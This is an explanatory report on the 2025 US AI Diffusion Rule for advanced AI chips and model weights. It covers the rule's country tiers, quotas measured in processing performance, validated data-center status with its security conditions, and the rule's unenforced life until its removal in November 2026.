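# Ranking countries by trust in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

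## US chip export controls before 2025 and the life of the rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted the world's countries into three groups and gave each group different access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and to the most capable closed AI models. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries could buy up to a limit, and countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, stayed under the strict controls they already faced.

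The Commerce Department dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and removed the rule's text in November 2026. Claims about what the rule would have done therefore rest on its wording or on forecasts.

### How export controls work

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Congress gave the President power over such exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the use. Similar rules cover reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS also publishes its policy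 for judging applications. Under a "presumption of approval", an applicant can expect to receive the license. Most exporters would not apply under a "presumption of denial" because they would expect BIS to refuse.

A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations to ship without applying for a license, as long as the exporter meets certain conditions. The Diffusion Rule formally required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but it relied heavily on exceptions that lifted most of the burden for close partners. An exporter shipping a chip to a Japanese company in Japan would have needed little more than a one-time certificate from the buyer and a written notice with each shipment.

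BIS decides which chips count as advanced mostly by their total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The top class of controlled chips begins at 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also belongs to that class if its performance per square millimeter is high enough, which keeps buyers from avoiding the controls by buying more, smaller chips. Lawyers call chips in the top class ".a" chips, after the paragraph of the control list that covers them, and those in the weaker controlled class ".b" chips.

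Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may never enter the United States. The US can still control such a chip through the foreign direct product rule. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US controls if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product in whole or in major part. Because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software, in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. But each version of the rule applies only to the destinations it specifies. The version for AI chips covered a list of restricted country groups until January 2025, when BIS replaced the list with the word "worldwide".

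These measures are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a country or user that the exporting government meant to exclude. Smuggling is the familiar form, but diversion can also happen without it. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no control applied.

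The rule also covered AI model weights, which BIS had not controlled before. Weights are the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until a model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. BIS reasoned that the code and the general design are often public, or easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train, so the weights are the part worth stealing. A thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once.

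The export controls did not cover renting chips remotely. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A data center could therefore rent its chips to a customer in a country to which shipping the same chips required a license.

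### The older country groups

BIS had been ranking countries for decades before 2025, though less neatly. Its standing lists are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Exporters consult them mainly to find out whether a license exception applies, according to the compliance guide *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*. The A groups hold countries that share agreements or export control regimes with the United States. The D groups hold countries that raise US concerns, sorted by type of concern. BIS moves a country when Washington's view of its government changes. For example, BIS (2019) moved Venezuela from a group with favorable treatment to D:1 for national security concerns, and to D:2, D:3 and D:4 for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns.

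Five of these groups matter for chips.

| Group | Basis for listing | Examples in 2023 | License needed for advanced chips from November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Closest export control partners | Japan, Poland, India | No |
| A:6 | Partners with narrower privileges | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | No |
| D:1 | National security concern | Vietnam, Kazakhstan | Yes, unless also in A:5 or A:6 |
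| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless also in A:5 or A:6 |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The lists overlap. Israel was in D:4 because of missile technology and in A:6 as a partner, and for AI chips the favorable listing took precedence. The groups reflected separate judgments about a country and didn't combine into a single grade. The Diffusion Rule gave each country one grade for one technology, and its list of 18 partners matched neither A:5 nor A:6. It included Taiwan, which was in A:6, but left out Poland and India, which were in the more favored A:5.

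### From one country to most of the world, 2022 to 2024

The chip controls began with China on 7 October 2022, when BIS released a rule that required a license to send advanced chips, computers containing them and some chip-making machines there. The rule also covered certain companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations BIS has singled out by name. BIS said the technology could be used to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military planning and to carry out mass surveillance.

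A control on one country gives its buyers a reason to purchase through neighboring countries. A year later, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Applications for most of the newly covered countries had a presumption of approval, so a Saudi buyer needed a license but could, under the rule's text, expect to get one. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to match.

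Under the other change, from 17 November 2023 an exporter needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian-owned company there. BIS added this headquarters test in response to the purchases through subsidiaries described above, and it has outlasted the Diffusion Rule. How well it works depends on how much sellers know about who owns their customers.

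In 2023, BIS also replied to 43 public comments on the first rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that cautious firms would stop making legal sales. BIS disagreed but simplified the definitions. Other commenters wanted more time before new controls took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

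By 2024, chip exports to so many countries needed licenses that BIS wanted a faster route for customers it trusted. In October 2024 it opened its validated end-user program to data centers. BIS would vet an operator in advance, and suppliers could then ship controlled chips to it without a license for each delivery, as long as the operator kept to agreed security conditions. Operators could apply from any country where these exports needed a license, except those in D:5. The Diffusion Rule later split this program in two. In December 2024, another rule added controls on more chip-making equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on.

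In all these steps, BIS was deciding which places should not receive even small numbers of advanced chips. With the Diffusion Rule, it turned to large numbers of chips going everywhere else, and so moved from listing suspect countries to ranking all countries. BIS argued that a cluster big enough to train a leading model was a security matter in any country, because even an ally with strong export controls carried some risk of theft or diversion.

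### Effective, unenforced, removed

BIS released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It took effect that day and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for three of its provisions. BIS had earlier warned about stockpiling, which a four-month wait could encourage, but it said it was placing new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry and wanted to give companies time to study them and comment. Shipments would also count against the new country limits from the effective date, which would have reduced the incentive to rush orders. Because of the wait, the rule's main obligations had not yet begun when the administration changed.

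Under the new administration, BIS said in a press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had instructed its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement.

An agency has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one; a press release is not enough. BIS did not issue one for 18 months. In the web version of the press release, the department announced a rescission, while in a PDF version dated 12 May it was *initiating* one. Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun a process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

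It is less clear why the removal took so long, but the most likely explanation is that BIS had tied removing the rule to replacing it, and the replacement stalled. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes an official agenda entry under which BIS would both rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it about two weeks later. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* cites a Reuters report in which a US official described it as an early draft that had never become settled policy.

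Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the 2025 announcement was procedurally lawful. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026, found nothing yet to review in the press release's planned rescission, because it was only a plan. But GAO held that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, because it was final, applied to every exporter, and suspended duties that the regulations still imposed.

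Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO compared the case with a 12-month period in which the Education Department suspended penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, whereas exporters' new duties stopped applying under the May 2025 order.

The decision did not lead to enforcement of the rule, but it left exporters facing legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should weigh their exposure, given a five-year limitation period for violations. In principle, a later administration could have investigated shipments that this one had chosen to ignore.

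A more practical question was whether the headquarters test still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for ".a" chips, which included the test, from its own section into the new worldwide license requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. Before 2025, the test was the only reason a seller of H100s needed a license to supply the Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia.

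Some lawyers had assumed that the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 remained in place after the 2025 announcement, and O'Melveny told its clients so. BIS acted as if they did. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), it kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Exporters were still asking in the spring whether the restrictions applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that BIS was still enforcing it. Non-enforcement covered only sales to customers without a parent or head office in Macau or a D:5 country. Genuine data center operators that already held such chips could keep using them for the time being.

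That answer needed a supplement, and on 17 June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that it also covered other products containing ".a" chips. The status of the most important control on Chinese companies abroad had been in doubt for a year because BIS had put it in a rule that its next leadership disowned.

BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the worldwide license requirement and named five countries as diversion risks. BIS noted that it had never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also removed the control on model weights and several license exceptions, but kept one exception, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach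 of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

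## How the rule ranked countries and what each tier could buy

Commentators called the rule's three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, although BIS did not use those names. Tier 1 was the United States and the 18 partners, and Tier 3 was Macau and the embargoed countries of Group D:5. Tier 2 was everywhere else, from Switzerland to Yemen, and BIS did not list its members.

### The two criteria

In the rule's preamble, BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. A country's government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

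Both criteria are vague. Under the first, BIS asked whether a government had taken measures but did not say how well they had to work. The second depends on a forecast of how companies will behave, and BIS did not define "ecosystem". The word could mean cloud companies and research labs, a defense industry that works with the Pentagon, or just a business community that favors the United States.

Six pages later, in explaining its control on model weights, BIS described the same list of countries differently. There, the ecosystem had to encourage firms to use AI for activities with significant economic benefits, and BIS did not mention security or foreign policy. A rich country with a busy technology sector and an independent foreign policy could meet this version of the criterion but not the first. BIS didn't explain the difference, which may be a drafting accident, since the sentence about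 model weights is also missing a word or two. A White House summary of the rule was closer to the first version, saying that the partners had "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with US security and foreign policy interests.

BIS published no scores, no thresholds and no reasons for individual countries, so nobody outside the government could check how it had applied the criteria. It also set out no procedure for moving up to Tier 1. BIS could have added a country at any time by amending the list, as it does with its older groups, but a government that wanted a place had no stated target to work toward. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas recommended "clear graduation requirements". As a fallback, he proposed a "Tier 2A" with larger quotas for countries that had large data center investments at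 stake and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

### The 18 partners and other measures of trust

Twelve of the partners were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

Tier 1 included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32, counting the United States. The other 19 NATO allies were in Tier 2, though Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the day of the rule's release, put the number at "almost two dozen". An American promise to defend a country therefore didn't guarantee it a place in Tier 1, nor was one required, since Ireland was included without one.

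BIS did not reuse its earlier country rankings for the Diffusion Rule. The table compares eight countries' places in the rule with their places on two older BIS lists: the A groups of export control partners, of which A:5 is the most favored, and a list of countries to which companies can more easily export encryption products.

| Country | EU member | NATO member | Partner group | On the encryption list | Diffusion Rule |
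|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes | No | A:5 | Yes | Tier 1 |
| South Korea | No | No | A:5 | No | Tier 1 |
| Taiwan | No | No | A:6 | No | Tier 1 |
| Poland | Yes | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Tier 2 |
| Portugal | Yes | Yes | A:5 | Yes | Tier 2 |
| Switzerland | No | No | A:5 | Yes | Tier 2 |
| India | No | No | A:5 | No | Tier 2 |
| Singapore | No | No | A:6 | No | Tier 2 |

The rule ranked Switzerland, Poland and India below Taiwan. The encryption list dates from 2004 and has 36 countries. It includes every EU member but neither South Korea nor Taiwan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's online copy of the regulations.

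The older groups do little to explain the new list. In the same copy, Argentina, Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece and Hungary have the same entries as France and Germany in the table of partner groups. All seven are in A:5 and belong to the same four international export control arrangements, which cover conventional arms and related goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear technology. Yet BIS put France and Germany in Tier 1 and the other five in Tier 2.

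The lists don't have to match, because BIS drew them up for different technologies at different times. A government could be careful with missile parts and still lack the staff to track thousands of servers. But BIS did not say this was why the lists differ.

Outside analysts had to infer how the countries were chosen. The Carnegie Endowment saw three kinds of partner on the list: the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and close NATO allies. CSIS sorted the list in much the same way. Taiwan's role in the supply chain probably best explains its inclusion, since rationing chips to the place that makes most of them would have been awkward.

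These categories describe the top tier better than they explain it. "Close NATO allies" has to include Spain and exclude Portugal, and Ireland isn't in NATO. CSIS suggested that BIS had also applied an unofficial "secondary filter" because it wanted partners whose controls and enforcement closely matched American ones. That fits the first criterion and might explain why Poland and the Baltic states were left out, but CSIS didn't compare enforcement records. For Switzerland's exclusion, CSIS pointed to the country's long tradition of neutrality, but Ireland is also neutral and was included.

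### Buying in Tier 1, and the headquarters test

Qualifying Tier 1 companies could buy any number of chips without the license the rule otherwise required worldwide, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

The exception required the buyer to promise, in a one-time certificate, not to pass the chips on to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, and not to supply any use or user that US rules prohibit. The buyer also had to promise not to rent outside companies enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for controlled weights. BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. By making this last promise a condition of buying the chips, BIS could restrict what a Tier 1 cloud company did for foreign customers without changing that position.

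The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The White House slightly exaggerated when it summarized these terms as "no restrictions".

A company could use the exception only if it was located in Tier 1 and both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in Tier 1. This restriction was much broader than the 2023 headquarters test, which applied only to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

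A Japanese company's data center in Osaka would have qualified, but an Indian company's data center in the same city would not have, even though the same Japanese laws would apply to it. An American company's data center in Mumbai would not have qualified either, because of its location. The Indian and American companies would have needed a license unless they were buying small quantities or had been approved as validated end users. A Chinese company's data center in Osaka would have faced a presumption of denial, as it did before the rule.

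It is less clear how BIS would have judged the two middle cases. One paragraph of the regulations presumed approval for exports to any place in Tier 1 or any company based there. The next applied a quota to exports to any place outside Tier 1 or any company based outside it. The American data center in Mumbai and the Indian one in Osaka fall under both paragraphs. The White House summary suggests that location would have decided the Mumbai case, because it described the quota as covering companies without approved status "located outside of close allies". BIS would presumably have had to settle the question in guidance if companies had ever applied.

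The 2023 test originally covered both classes of controlled chip, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The later doubt about whether the test still applied concerned only the stronger ".a" chips, because BIS left the ".b" part in place.

### Small orders and other exemptions in Tier 2

A Tier 2 buyer could buy a small number of chips without a license, apply for a license under its country's quota, obtain approved status for much larger quantities, or rent computing power from someone else.

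The small-order exception, officially called Low Processing Performance, covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this well below what a company would need to train the most advanced models. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to fall under the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations.

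BIS required the seller to ship directly to the buyer, so distributors couldn't use the exception. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take its purchases from all sellers over the annual limit, and had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. The seller had to forward the certificate within 30 days and give notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. The regulations defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate with 20 subsidiaries would have had one allowance to share among them.

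Small orders did not count against a country's quota. BIS capped how much each buyer could order this way but not the number of buyers, so the quota was less strict than it looks. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than their country's entire quota for those three years. A typical Tier 2 country might not have had ten such buyers, since the yearly maximum of about 1,700 H100s cost roughly $40 million. The chips would also have been spread among ten owners, making it harder to build the large clusters that most concerned BIS.

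Two other exceptions removed some transactions from the system entirely. Outside Tier 3, companies could sell ".a" chips without a license if the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centers, which helped sellers of powerful gaming cards. Private companies could also receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as they didn't use them to train AI models and kept records of what entered and left each facility. BIS added this exception to protect supply chains. Without it, a factory in Malaysia that assembled servers for American customers might have used up Malaysia's quota with machines that were only passing through.

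### The country allocation

For larger orders, BIS gave each Tier 2 country an allocation of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. It would presume approval for license applications until the licensed total reached that figure, then apply a policy of denial.

For China, BIS used the phrase "presumption of denial", which leaves some room for exceptions. Taken literally, the wording was stricter on Polish applications above the allocation than on applications from China. BIS probably didn't intend this, and Polish buyers would have had other ways to get chips.

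BIS planned to count the computing power it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025 and publish running totals on its website. The totals would exclude chips a country already had and chips that later broke, went missing or left the country, so a country could replace failed hardware without losing part of its allocation. Every application needed a purchase order or a similar contract, and licenses would generally last one year. These requirements would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it had no firm plan to buy. Licenses within each allocation would be granted first come, first served, though CSIS expected governments to intervene and decide which projects got the chips.

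BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same starting amount under what it called "uniform default country allocations". It did not adjust them for population, the size of the economy, existing data centers, past compliance with export controls, or whether the country had a working export control system. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, could have received one H100 for every eight people, while India could have received one for every 28,000 or so.

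The differences mattered most where companies were planning large data centers. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that Malaysia would have about 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, so 50,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts, or 2% of that capacity. Not all of Malaysia's data centers were meant for AI, and approved companies could have installed chips outside the allocation. But Malaysia would still have reached its limit quickly, while many other Tier 2 countries had no plans large enough to approach it.

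BIS said it set the allocations to limit the risk of diversion and to encourage companies to seek approved status. The second reason helps explain why it used the same figure for every country with an allocation, since it meant to make finer distinctions company by company. A single company with national approved status could eventually have held more than six times as many chips in one country as that country's entire allocation.

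### What the limits meant in chips

BIS set its limits in TPP because a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each faster chip. Dividing a limit by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips it allows. A limit of 790 million TPP allows 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each.

Nvidia's B200, which was about to replace the H100 in early 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 36,000, so the same allocation would cover about 22,000 B200s. CSIS's conversion implies a TPP of about 60,000 for each GPU in Nvidia's later GB300 systems.

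| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Tier 1 purchases that triggered a report to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,300 |

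CSIS took such figures as evidence that generous-looking limits would shrink. It estimated that, if hardware performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the country allocation would cover only about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027. This is a little misleading, because the smaller number of chips would provide the same total computing power. By the rule's measure, 22,000 B200s could do roughly the same work as 50,000 H100s, and would probably cost less.

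The country allocation of 50,000 H100s was large in 2025, but by the end of 2027 it would have been much further behind the computing power of leading companies. CSIS priced that many chips at about $1.25 billion, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about half as many chips of an older and weaker type. But BIS said that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year. It accounted for this growth in the limits for companies with national approved status, which were to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but set the country allocation as one total for 2025 through 2027. BIS said it would review allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it did not commit to raising them.

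### Doubling the allocation through government assurances

A Tier 2 government could get up to twice the allocation if it assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the negotiations. Once the US government was satisfied, BIS would add the country to a second list, directly below the list of Tier 1 partners. A company could also start the process by stating in its license application that it wanted more chips than the allocation permitted and naming the foreign officials whom BIS should contact.

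BIS did not specify what a government had to promise. The White House said the arrangements would align a country's efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious connection to preventing diversion, and BIS did not mention it in this context, so the White House may have wanted to use access to chips as leverage for other goals. The increase was "up to" 100%, so a government could have made commitments and received less than double.

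This was the closest the rule came to moving a country up a tier, but a country that gave assurances would still have had an allocation, and its companies would still have failed the headquarters test for the Tier 1 exception. BIS published the second list with no countries on it. The list was still empty in September 2025, four months after BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

### Tier 3

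BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and for companies based there. They could not use the small-order exception, and they had no allocation and no route to approved status.

In December 2023, the D:5 list printed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included 23 countries, among them Cyprus, a member of the EU. But the State Department had suspended its arms restrictions on Cyprus for a year, and its list takes precedence over the one BIS prints. Cyprus was therefore "effectively removed", according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), although BIS had not yet deleted the name.

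Tier 3 countries were cut off from the top data center chips but could still get some less powerful ones, although CSIS described the tier as "locked out entirely". Under an exception BIS created in 2023, a company could ship ".b" chips to China, as well as ".a" chips not designed or marketed for data centers, if it notified BIS at least 25 days in advance and BIS did not object. The Diffusion Rule kept this exception but also required sellers to report a chip's memory bandwidth, what else BIS had approved for the same customer in the past year, and whether the customer would combine the chips into a cluster. BIS expected the extra information to speed up its reviews and lead it to approve more of these shipments at the first stage.

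## Trusted data centers and closed model weights

A company could avoid most of the limits on a Tier 2 country by getting approved status for its data centers there. BIS offered universal validated end user status (UVEU) to companies based in Tier 1 and national validated end user status (NVEU) to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3. Both required companies to accept strict conditions on their owners, staff, buildings and customers.

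Chips shipped under universal or national status did not count toward the country allocation. BIS said this explicitly only about national status, but it follows for universal status because that status also removed the need for a license, and BIS counted only licensed chips toward the allocation.

One company may own a data center's chips while another runs them and a third guards the building. BIS required the owner of the chips to apply. A separate operator needed its own approval. If the owner could not vouch for some part of the work, it had to name the company responsible and supply that company's written commitments.

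| | Universal status (UVEU) | National status (NVEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in Tier 1 | Companies based anywhere outside Tier 3 |
| Where it applied | Every country outside Tier 3 | One country per approval |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power | A fixed ceiling per company and country |
| Time for BIS to decide | 30 days from a complete application | None given |
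| Further conditions | None beyond the published list | BIS could add more, depending on the country |
| List of customers | Not required | Required |

### Universal status and the placement limits

Universal status suited the large American cloud companies, which wanted to build in many countries without applying in each one. But BIS still wanted 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before a company moved chips between countries. It kept the right to require a license for such a move.

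BIS allowed a company with universal status to place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. If the company was based in the United States, it also had to keep at least half of its total there. BIS calculated the total by adding up the TPP of all controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

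A US company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s could place at most 500,000 of them outside the United States. Of those, at most 250,000 could go to Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. The company would need to build in at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full 250,000, because three could take only 210,000. Once it reached the 25% limit, it would have to add three chips in Tier 1 for each further chip in Tier 2.

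A Japanese company of the same size would have faced only the 25% and 7% limits. It could have kept no chips in Japan and put 750,000 in Norway. Security therefore can't easily explain the 50% limit, since BIS would have let non-American companies keep any number of chips in Norway. The limit was more likely meant to keep the American AI industry in the United States. BIS gave no reasons for any of the three percentages, which later drew complaints from companies.

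Percentage limits also favor larger companies. The company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire allocation of 50,000, while a rival with 100,000 H100s could put only 7,000 there.

### National status and the rising ceilings

A Tier 2 company could apply only for national status, and had to apply separately for each country where it wanted to build. BIS capped each approved company's installed computing power in each country, and raised the cap every quarter until 2027.

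| Period | Ceiling (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
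| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures are running totals. A company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could have added 20,000 more by June, and it could replace chips that broke.

BIS meant the ceilings to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Each ceiling therefore implies a rough forecast of the size needed a year earlier, which would be about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. BIS mentioned an "extensive analysis" behind the numbers but did not include it in the rule.

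Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. Three of them in India could together have held 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, nearly 20 times India's allocation. The 12-month lag depended on the companies not pooling their chips.

American companies could also apply for national status, which would have allowed many of them more chips in a single country. In 2027, a company would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total before 7% of them exceeded the national ceiling of 320,000. A company with a very large project in one Tier 2 country might well have preferred national status, despite a slower decision and more questions about its customers.

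BIS was less clear about whether a company could earn national status without its government's help. In the section on applications, it said that assurances between the company's government and the United States "may be sought" before it approved a company. In the list of conditions, it said companies were eligible *if* the two governments had an arrangement, and that it could revoke their status if either government withdrew. The first version lets a well-run company overcome its country's ranking, but under the second, a Polish or Indian company could do everything BIS asked of it and still fail because its government had not reached a deal with Washington.

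### What a company had to promise

BIS put most of the conditions for both statuses in a supplement of 19 numbered paragraphs. Another supplement listed what an application had to contain. A company needed either a record of running secure data centers, obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.

Some of the strictest conditions concerned ties to China and the rest of Tier 3. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to military or military-intelligence users, including through joint research. They had to follow American rules on outbound investment even if they were not American. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, which would have ruled out Huawei's. These conditions went well beyond stopping Nvidia chips from being diverted to China, because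 a Malaysian or Emirati cloud company would have had to choose between American and Chinese technology.

The company had to report joint ventures with Tier 3 companies, and any of its shares or debt that Tier 3 companies held. BIS exempted stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only in companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange. For example, a cloud company listed in London didn't have to report a Chinese shareholding that small, but one listed in Singapore did. BIS would then assess foreign influence using the rules the US government applies to defense contractors with access to classified information.

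Under the conditions, staff who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service should not get unescorted access to the data center, and those who had worked for a Tier 3 company needed extra vetting. The company operating the data center also had to run a program to detect insiders who might steal from it or help others do so.

For buildings and networks, BIS adopted FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. It added requirements that server rooms have no windows and that the site have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also needed procedures to prevent "seizure of chips", most obviously by a host government, though BIS didn't say by whom.

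The company also had to store controlled model weights on devices that held nobody else's data, and limit how fast information could leave those devices through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A company could hardly run a useful service at a lower speed, so most connections would have needed the restriction.

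Other paragraphs covered the chips from delivery to disposal. The company had to agree on a shipping plan with the supplier, inspect what arrived, report thefts within 30 days and make sure discarded chips could not be used for prohibited purposes. It could not pass chips on to anyone in Tier 3 or let its chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions on buildings, networks and staff vetting. A company approved in mid-2025 could have received tens of thousands of chips months before it had to guard them to the required standard. BIS dropped enforcement of the whole rule before the deadline, so no company ever had to meet these conditions.

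### What an outsider could have checked

An accredited outside assessor had to certify the security of buildings and networks every year. For most of the other conditions, BIS relied on information from the company, which it could check by inspecting records and sites.

| Condition | Evidence | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Building and network security | Annual certificate | Accredited assessor |
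| Number and location of chips | Half-yearly count for each facility | BIS inspection and comparison with sellers' reports |
| Tier 3 shareholders and lenders | Company's own report | Public share records, for some companies |
| Staff vetting | Company's plan and records | BIS inspection |
| Customers' use of the chips | Usage logs, plus a customer list for national status | BIS audit of the logs |
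| No training of controlled models in Tier 2 | Company's promise and usage logs | BIS audit of the logs |

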